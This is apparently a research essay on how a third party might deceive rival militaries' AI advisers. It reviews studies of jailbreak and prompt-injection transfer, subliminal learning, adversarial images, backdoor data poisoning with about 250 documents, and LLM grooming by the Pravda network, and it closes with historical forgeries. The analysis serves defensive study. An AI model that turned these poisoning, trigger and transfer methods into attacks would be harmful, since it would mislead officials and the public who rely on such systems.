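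A shared brand name is weaker evidence that two models are related than shared weights are, because developers usually train each new generation afresh. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attacks on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks made for one generation drew harmful content from it 12 to 34 per cent of the time, but from other generations only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. Models released closer together may have more in common. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks transferred readily between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

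### What distillation passes on

In distillation, the student model can pick up both the mistakes in its teacher's answers and weaknesses that those answers don't show.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) on 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts internally. In all the most similar pairs, jailbreaks that worked on one model often worked on the other, and this was also true of some dissimilar pairs.

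They then deliberately made models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a model from one family (the student) on answers that a model from another family (the teacher) gave to about 52,000 harmless instructions. Afterwards, jailbreaks made against the student worked better on the teacher, even though the student had seen none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. This is the most direct evidence that distillation can create a shared vulnerability between models from different companies. However, it concerns refusals, and an adviser misreading a photograph is a different kind of failure.

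A stranger kind of inheritance is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named cats. The trait passed reliably between copies of GPT-4o and of the GPT-4.1 models, and the team also saw the effect in a Qwen model.

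Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves all its weights a little towards the teacher's, including those that affect what it says about cats. If they started with different weights, the same training should push the student in some unrelated direction.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by varying what teacher and student had in common. They used small open models, mostly of 160 million parameters, and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no favourite animal. The table gives the share of students that had a stronger preference than every control, and the median rise in preference among them.

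| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither architecture nor family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Hidden traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but rarely and weakly, and other teams found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but only when both came from the same base model. A student built on a different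 base, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, also passed between copies of one model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of training a LoRA add-on, whereas Tang and colleagues still saw it in their smallest models. The effect also depended heavily on context. One student's preference for wolves showed up in 50 per cent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those in its training, and in 13 per cent when the researchers left them out. A ministry that writes its own instructions might therefore suppress an inherited trait without noticing it. These experiments did not test whether such a trait survives later fine-tuning by a new owner.

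### Common data, common methods and common mistakes

Where two companies share no weights, the error correlation between their models shows the combined effect of overlapping data and similar training methods.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 per cent expected by chance. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company and having the same base architecture each raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

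Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a stricter measure. They calculated

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Among 130 models, similarity between different developers' products rose with accuracy. The questions' difficulty explained little of the trend, and it was stronger in models with training to follow instructions, which suggests that common methods play some part.

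In one experiment, however, a shared training method did not make models' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues gave three open models from different companies the same preference training, a common method that rewards a model for better answers. The average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Among the newer models they tested, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers more than 90 per cent of the time, but these models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

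If one government used a leading commercial model and the other a small open one, the two models' ordinary mistakes might therefore have little in common. But the open models in this comparison had at most 9 billion parameters and were right only about two-thirds of the time. A large open model could be much closer to the leading commercial ones.

Forecasting and estimation resemble an adviser's work more than multiple-choice tests do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of this correlation comes from the measure, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made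 rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 when the influence of extreme values was reduced, and models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) comes closest to showing how much it would help a third party if the rivals' models came from the same family. The study tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 in pairs from the same family and 0.26 in pairs from different families. But same-family pairs both accepted a false statement 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for mixed pairs, and with another type of probe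 the rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs. The rate also depended on the models' individual accuracy, and ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent for particular pairs.

The maker's name is a poor guide to which models will fail on the same inputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the structure of 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Pairs of models whose answers were more alike in structure also shared more wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the link was modest. The method needs only a model's written output, so it could help where a government keeps secret which model its system was built from.

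A plausible false story might therefore mislead two capable advisers even if they have no known connection. Common lineage makes shared mistakes more likely, but for ordinary mistakes the increase is far smaller than the one from 0.2 to 0.8 in the worked example.

### Deliberate attacks on current models

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple explanation of why adversarial inputs follow a different pattern. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of fixed weights. A second network rotates φ(x) and applies the same rotation to its weights, so both networks always give the same output. Any change to x therefore harms both equally.

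Altering the internal numbers directly affects the two networks differently, because those numbers mean something else in the second network. If the rotation is random, the average effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first, where H is the number of internal numbers. With 4,096 of them, that is 1.2 per cent. Models need to behave alike to share a weakness to altered inputs, but sharing a weakness to altered representations also requires them to be alike inside.

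The theory helps explain some conflicting results. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that adversarial text made against open models also worked on commercial ones, including GPT-4. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) tested more models and found that transfer was inconsistent, and especially poor for Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Two other teams found in 2024 that jailbreaks hidden in images did not seem to transfer at all. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts on an image-reading model more like an internal change than like text. They made adversarial text against two such models and tried it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with some sign that the text worked better on models with the same underlying language model as the original two.

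The experiments closest to a third party planting documents are on prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions to the model that reads it. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested automated attacks on AI agents that handled email, banking and travel. Attacks developed against a small open model also worked well on new tasks with that model, but not on GPT-5. This may not be because the models have different origins, since GPT-5 also resisted attacks aimed directly at it. The better of the two attack methods succeeded about 5 per cent of the time on GPT-5, compared with 45 per cent on a small Qwen model.

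In a public competition, how often an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had originally beaten. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The few that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others. Those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on weaker models, but never on Claude Opus 4.5.

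Robustness explains these results better than shared origin does. An instigator who fooled the more robust of two advisers would have a fair chance of fooling the other, whether or not the two were related, but fooling the weaker one would be little indication of success against the stronger. Participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another, which probably inflates the transfer rates. They also knew exactly what task each agent was doing, which an outsider trying to mislead a defence ministry would not know.

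Images have become the most worrying case. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so slightly that people should not notice, to make models describe a different scene. They did this without access to the models' inner workings. Across ten leading commercial models, the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time on average, against 36 and 44 per cent for two earlier methods. Its success rates on GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 were between 77 and 82 per cent. Six commercial models described the same false scene when shown the same altered picture. Having the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them.

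These rates are close to the 0.8 that the worked example assumed only for related advisers, yet they hold across models from competing companies. A third party using altered images may therefore not need the two governments' models to have a common origin. The deception would work only if officials didn't look at the images themselves, because a person who opens one sees the original scene. The risk is greatest where a model sorts thousands of images and people read only its summary.

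### What the two militaries are known to use

Ample public evidence shows that commercial models are used in American military work, and US Central Command's use of Claude is the clearest wartime example. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes AI companies working with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data, and mentions a contractor, Primer, that advertises software for writing targeting reports from public sources. In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for American national security users.

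Evidence from China is thinner. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. The report gives no sign that any commander has relied on the tool. In 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military procurement notices named DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model weights anyone can download, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's software. Procurement notices show what military units want to buy, but not whether officers would consult the system in a crisis.

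Llama is therefore the best-documented common ancestor, but the two known systems are built on different generations of it. If attacks transfer between generations of Llama as they do between generations of Gemma, those made for one system would seldom work on the other. Their failures would overlap much more if both sides tuned the same recent release, which is possible, though no public record seems to establish it.

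Distillation could also link the two sides' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. If Anthropic's accusation is right and Chinese officers use DeepSeek's models as advisers, an American command and its Chinese counterpart may have consulted Claude and a model trained on Claude's answers. American use of Claude is on record, but the distillation is a competitor's allegation and the Chinese use is only partly documented. Any claim that DeepSeek's models inherited a particular weakness from Claude is an inference from experiments like those of Angell and colleagues.

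Influence also runs in the other direction. In January 2025 DeepSeek openly released versions of Llama and Qwen that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. An organisation that adopts one of these gets weights from Meta or Alibaba and learned behaviour from DeepSeek, so the country a model is attributed to is a poor guide to where its flaws came from.

### How secrecy could weaken the link

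Military systems differ from the public models in these experiments. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from a Washington think tank, explains why the Pentagon might prefer open models. The Pentagon could run them on its own computers without certifying an outside developer, and contractors could adapt them with classified information. China's armed forces have much the same reasons to prefer open models. If both militaries used the same model, each would tune its copy differently and give it different instructions and secret documents.

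Secret documents probably offer the most protection against a planted story. An adviser that can retrieve radar tracks or intercepted messages can check a forged report against them, and the rival's adviser will have different records. These records help less when the story concerns a place where neither side has good sources.

How much private tuning protects a model is harder to judge. It offered almost no protection in the image study, but adversarial text transferred poorly to the adapted models in *Snare*. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that building military systems on commercial models exposes them to attack, because outsiders can study the underlying public model. They suggest that governments may need to keep military and commercial models separate.

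A closed network prevents an outsider from testing attacks on the real system, but planted material can still get in if analysts copy in web pages and videos from the public internet, which an adviser on foreign affairs would need. Isolation may also slow updates. That could leave the two sides with different versions, making the same attack less likely to work on both, or it could preserve an old flaw after the developer has fixed it in the public version.

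Researchers could test much of this without access to secrets. They could have two teams each tune the same open model on the documents of a different fictional army, then show both advisers the same misleading reports and pictures. The result would replace the invented 0.8 with a measured figure, but no such experiment appears to be public.

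## Planting false material in what models learn and look up

A third party can influence an AI adviser without breaking into any computers, by publishing false material on the open web. A developer may collect the material and train a model on it, which is called data poisoning, or an adviser may find it while searching the web for an answer. Poisoned training data takes months or years to have an effect, but the effect is then stored in the model's weights and in every copy of them. A page that an adviser looks up can mislead it on the day of publication, but usually stops doing so once the search tool no longer returns the page.

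Either method could reach both rivals at once, even if their advisers were not built from the same model, because both advisers may have learned from the same public pages or may search them.

### How little poison a model needs

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could, in practice, poison the huge web collections used to train models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) recounts the earlier team's estimate that an attacker might have altered up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would have been about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training set.

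Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues found that about 420,000 were enough.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it read a particular phrase, called the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

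The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the team fine-tuned finished models to accept harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A ministry could not count on a large volume of its own documents to dilute a few bad ones, though an outsider would first have to get them into the ministry's files.

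A false belief is probably harder to plant than a trigger. A trigger can be a meaningless phrase that appears nowhere else, so no honest document contradicts what the model learns about it. Thousands of accurate pages contradict a lie about a famous event, and 250 documents would hardly be enough to outweigh them. That number may be a better guide to planting lies about a remote island or an obscure militia that few reliable sources have described. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

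In *Propaganda AI*, researchers gave a model a stance on a concept by fine-tuning it on a small, biased collection of texts, without any rare trigger phrase. A stance such as suspicion of one country's navy could affect the model's answers to many questions. But the researchers controlled the fine-tuning, unlike someone who only posts pages on the web.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the much longer process that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. One team reported in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived that process, but its models had at most 7 billion weights. Another team found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but it had inserted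 them after the initial training.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab is more pessimistic. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), it writes that once harmful content is in a model's weights, only a full and very expensive retraining can fix the model. But the experiments with clean text suggest that ordinary further training may partly fix it.

### From the web into a training set

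DFRLab searched for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly 2 billion items a month and supplies much of the text for open AI models. It looked in particular for the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is many times 250, but a tiny fraction of the archive, and developers filter what they take from it.

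To test whether archived propaganda had reached a model, the lab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles and let it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of a different Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed at an earlier stage, because the archive's software could not read the articles on its sites.

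Volume alone does not determine what a model learns, and DFRLab concludes that success often depends on chance. A model may also be able to reproduce an article word for word and still identify it as false when asked. The test could not establish whether models had learned from the Pravda network's own articles, because Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

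Some developers now filter out such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one team removed the Pravda network and other domains under European Union sanctions from its training data, and reports that the team knew of no earlier model whose makers had done this. If only one of the two rivals' suppliers filtered out the false material, the deception would mislead only the other rival.

### The Pravda network as a real-world test

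The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 sites and produces nothing original. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put its 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. Few people read them. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

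Because the network publishes so much text for so few readers, several research groups concluded that the text is meant for machines, a tactic they call LLM grooming. Sadeghi and Blachez, of the monitoring company NewsGuard, also quote a Moscow-based propagandist, John Mark Dougan, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Their audit seemed to confirm this, since ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time.

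Later teams asked other questions and got very different rates. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reused some of NewsGuard's questions and added new ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) counted citations of Russian state sources instead of false claims. In 2026 the British think tank Demos tested claims from one Russian group under European sanctions, according to the Ukrainian news report *Дослідження* (InternetUA, 2026). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) covered falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) deliberately chose subjects that mainstream media had not covered. The largest study, summarised in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), drew its questions from both propaganda and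 ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories, 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in 5 languages, 4 chatbots, 300 answers | 18% cited Russian state-linked sources |
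| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from 5 models | About 1 in 6 supported the group's claims |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, 6 chatbots | About a quarter failed to debunk the story |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 answers from each of 2 models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions, 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

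Much of the difference comes from how the studies chose their questions. Alyukov and colleagues got 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, almost all to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not reported. They attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. GDI asked only about such subjects and got the highest rate. Greene and Shapiro found the lowest rates on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

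The wording of a question also affects which sources the answer cites. In Maristany de las Casas's test, 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-linked sources. The share rose to 18 per cent when the question assumed a pro-Russian view and to 24 per cent when it demanded evidence for one.

The studies also count different things. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard combined claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation, and never published its full set of questions. GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if a warning follows. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For the French model Mistral Large, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent.

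*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), a preprint of the largest study, criticises earlier audits for asking few questions and choosing them opaquely. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how often the public encounters propaganda. But an instigator would choose the most favourable subject it could find, so GDI's hand-picked questions are the better guide to what it could achieve.

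Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to grooming, and conclude that foreign manipulation is a smaller risk than uneven coverage. But they acknowledge that people may create voids artificially, and someone can also deliberately exploit a void that already exists. It hardly matters to two governments reading the same false page whether it ranked high because of a clever campaign or because nobody else had written about the subject.

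Most of these results probably reflect what the chatbots looked up, not what they learned in training. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard's broader measure of false answers about the news rose from 18 to 35 per cent in a year. Over the same period, chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions. The companies could in principle undo an effect that comes from web search by blocking the sites.

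Blocking sites may not remove the claim, though. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 answers with and without it. The list cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Once a story has spread through many fringe outlets, as Lawfare describes, a system that summarises the web can pick it up from almost anywhere.

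### One web behind unrelated models

Some causes of this weakness affect every developer. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that the best newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar is free. Any model that relies on the open web therefore gets a selection skewed towards free sources.

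In the GDI test, two models from different companies and continents failed at almost the same rate. Both repeated the same kinds of claim, though they drew on different pages. Claude used the Russian outlets TASS, RT and Sputnik, which the researchers never saw Mistral do.

There is less evidence on Chinese models. In Maristany de las Casas's study, DeepSeek's V3.2 cited Russian state media, including RT and Sputnik, 13 times, and ChatGPT cited more Russian sources than any other chatbot tested. An American and a Chinese model therefore draw on some of the same state outlets, but a citation does not show that either accepted a false claim.

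Simple arithmetic shows how shared reading can make two unrelated models fail together. Suppose that one subject in ten is a data void. On those subjects each adviser repeats a planted claim 70 per cent of the time, and on all others 10 per cent of the time. These rates loosely follow GDI and Greene and Shapiro, while the one in ten is invented. Each adviser then repeats 16 per cent of planted claims overall. If their errors were independent, both would repeat the same claim 0.16², or 2.6 per cent, of the time. In fact both do so

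0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.058,

or 5.8 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.24. The advisers have nothing in common here except the gaps in what they can read.

An instigator who picks a void does much better, because both advisers then repeat the claim 49 per cent of the time (0.7²). The chance that both present it as fact is only about 7 per cent, using the rates for Claude and Mistral and assuming that each model's caution is independent of the other's.

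**Language** could let a third party reach each side separately, since American officials would mostly ask in English and Chinese officials in Chinese. Maristany de las Casas found that five European languages led to roughly similar sources. But Euronews (2026) reports that a study by the group Policy Genome found that the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain disinformation. The study put seven questions about well-known Russian falsehoods to six chatbots, including DeepSeek and Alice, from the Russian company Yandex. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi reports that the four Western chatbots answered between 86 and 95 per cent correctly.

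A study in *Nature*, discussed by Hendrix (2026) in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, offers the best evidence that large amounts of slanted text change commercial models. NPR reports that models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked the same questions in English. The researchers attribute this to the state's control of Chinese-language media. No third party could copy the advantage a state gains by dominating what people write in a language for decades. The result also suggests that two officials who consult the same model in different languages may get different accounts of the same event.

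**Existing leanings** are another obstacle. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese falsehoods 60 per cent of the time in a NewsGuard audit. Such a model might accept a planted story that flatters Beijing and resist one that blames it, while an American model might do the reverse. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) also finds stable leanings on the war in Ukraine that differ between models.

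An outsider also can't easily predict these leanings from a model's purpose. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four models fine-tuned from the same base for different language communities. When they asked questions in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly.

### Planted material in a crisis

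Poisoned training data is a poor tool for provoking a particular war because it may take years to reach the models. DFRLab suggests that capable open models may only now be being trained on Pravda material, although the English-language site has been growing since 2023. An instigator would have to guess years ahead which dispute will matter, and hope that both governments adopt models trained on the planted material.

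Another weakness of a planted trigger is that it does nothing unless it appears in what the model reads. Two ministries that write in different languages, with their own code names and standard instructions, would seldom use the same rare phrase. A trigger made of common words would appear more often, but it would also activate in routine use and in tests, long before any crisis. The kind of stance that *Propaganda AI* describes avoids this problem because it depends on the subject rather than the wording. It could make an adviser slightly more likely to blame one country, but it could not by itself make the adviser report an attack that never happened.

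Planting pages for an adviser to look up suits a crisis better than planting training data. An instigator can write the pages after the dispute has begun, and one who stages the incident knows the subject before anyone else does. In the first hours after an explosion at sea, few reliable reports exist, which makes the subject a data void. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The void shrinks as reporters and fact-checkers publish, so the plan depends on leaders reading the story and acting on it quickly.

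Alyukov and colleagues say ordinary users will rarely meet this problem, because it arises only when someone asks a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions, and in a crisis they may also ask leading ones. If each side's officials ask for evidence that the other sank a ship, a vague planted report could support both accusations. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the effect of wording varies between models. Grok, for example, cited about as many Russian sources for neutral questions as for loaded ones.

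GDI's test included a false claim that might matter in a war: Russian state-aligned sites had reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken it, Mistral gave a different answer each time, from a plain yes to a statement that no evidence existed. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. An instigator could not rely on either model to confirm the false claim, and officials who asked Mistral twice might notice the contradiction.

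Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, warns that compromised AI surveillance systems could give a nuclear-armed state a false sense of imminent threat. The warning is about interference with military data and sensors, which is much harder than publishing web pages. But an adviser that reads only the public internet is exposed to planted stories much as a commercial chatbot is. Secret records protect an adviser only if its operators give it access to them and it gives them more weight than what it finds online.

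## Fabricated evidence in a crisis

A model can read a forged document correctly and still mislead the people who rely on it. If somebody fakes an order for a missile strike, the adviser may summarise every line accurately, and the mistake is treating the order as genuine. The same is true of a cloned voice, an invented satellite image or a false radio message. An adversarial input, by contrast, works by making the model misread. A model can also misread material when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified materials on board, apparently with no forgery involved.

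Officials who look at a subtly altered picture themselves can see what it really shows, but looking protects them much less against a forgery, which is usually meant to fool people too. A forgery's success also depends less on whether the two states' models are related, because a fake good enough to fool experienced officers in both capitals will probably fool whatever models they use.

Armies have long forged messages for their enemies to find. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. People tend to trust a message they think they have overheard, because it doesn't seem meant for them. An instigator could exploit this tendency by staging the leak of a forged order to the state that the order threatens.

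### The map that Roosevelt cited

On 27 October 1941, six weeks before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt announced on the radio that he had "a secret map made in Germany by Hitler's government". It divided South America and part of Central America into five states, which Roosevelt said would be under German domination. The threat lay in these redrawn borders. According to Big Think's *A Map of Nazi South America (Forged by the British)*, the map's legend described only the main air routes of a "United States of South America".

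The map was a fake, and the evidence points to British Security Coordination, the New York office of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Its head, William Stephenson, was trying to bring the United States into the war. The historian Nicholas Cull, quoted in Mental Floss' *The Astounding Counterfeit Nazi Invasion Map You’ve Never Heard Of*, says the office based the map loosely on real German ones and moved the borders "to maximally upset everybody". A memoir by one of Stephenson's staff describes an earlier plan to leave the map in Cuba for the FBI to discover. The American Conservative's *The Campaign to Lie America Into World War II* (2019) says the British lyricist Eric Maschwitz forged both the map and a second document that Roosevelt cited in the same speech, a supposed Nazi plan to abolish the world's religions.

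Big Think is more cautious and calls the British origin probable but not provable. Accounts of the cover story also conflict. In one, a British agent took the map from a German courier's bag after a car crash in Buenos Aires. In another, it came from a raid on a Nazi safe house. The accounts differ only on how the map reached the Americans, and British authorship is by far the most likely explanation.

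Stephenson passed the map to William Donovan, who ran Roosevelt's new intelligence office. Henry Hemming, who wrote a book about the British campaign, says that most of what Donovan's office sent to the White House came from British sources (Little, 2020, *The Secret British Campaign to Persuade the US to Enter WWII*). The State Department was more suspicious. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, warned Secretary of State Cordell Hull about "false scares" (The National Interest, *The History of Fake News*).

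Historians disagree about whether this warning reached Roosevelt. The National Interest says that nobody told the president about his officials' differing views. Hemming told The American Conservative that Berle showed Roosevelt a dossier of three British fabrications in September 1941. He considers it "extremely likely" that Roosevelt suspected the map was fake. Cull points to a draft of the speech in which Roosevelt crossed out a claim that the map was "of undoubted authenticity". If Hemming and Cull are right, the forgery succeeded mainly by giving Roosevelt an argument he wanted, rather than by deceiving him.

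The German reaction makes this an unusually close precedent for two-sided provocation. Hitler knew the map was false because his government had not made it. Hemming argues that it enraged him and contributed to his decision to declare war on the United States on 11 December. In his speech that day, Hitler accused Roosevelt of inciting war and then falsifying its causes. On this reading, the map turned each side further against the other, although only one side had to believe it. Americans blamed Germany for a plan it did not have, while Hitler held Roosevelt responsible for a forgery the British had made.

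Still, the map can't have mattered much. Japan had just attacked Pearl Harbor, and American and German ships had already fought in the Atlantic. Little reports that support for declaring war rose from 7 per cent of Americans in May 1940 to an apparent majority by November 1941, and most of that change must have come before the speech or from other causes. Britain was also an unusual third party because it was already fighting Germany and wanted an ally. That makes it more like Kahn's desperate nation than a bystander hoping two rivals would destroy each other.

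### A false nuclear threat from Israel

The story that drew a nuclear warning from Pakistan's defence minister in December 2016 was a much cruder fake. In the AWD News headline, Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops into Syria. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) points out that the article's first paragraph contradicted the headline. According to Dunya News, the article quoted Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned as defence minister in May, instead of Avigdor Lieberman, who held the post at the time.

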